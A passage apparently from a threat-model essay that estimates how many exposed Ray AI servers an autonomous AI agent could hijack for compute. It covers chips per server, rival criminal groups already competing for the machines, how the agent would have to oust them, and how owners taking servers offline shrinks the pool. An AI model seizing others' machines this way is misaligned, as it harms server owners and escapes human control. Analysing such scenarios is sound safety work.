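Some of the other assumptions could also be badly wrong. Many AI servers have eight chips, which would multiply the computing power in every row by up to eight. Ray is only one of many programs through which an agent might get in, so there could be far more targets. But Lumelsky and Elbaz found several criminal groups already competing for the exposed Ray servers, killing one another's miners and blocking the mining pools their rivals used. An agent would have to remove these groups and keep new ones out.

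The pool could also shrink quickly. EternalBlue's targets dwindled over years as people replaced old computers, but the owner of an exposed Ray server can protect it from this attack by taking it off the public internet, without a patch or new hardware. If the owners of half the suitable servers did that, the agent in the middle case would hold about 190 machines instead of 380.
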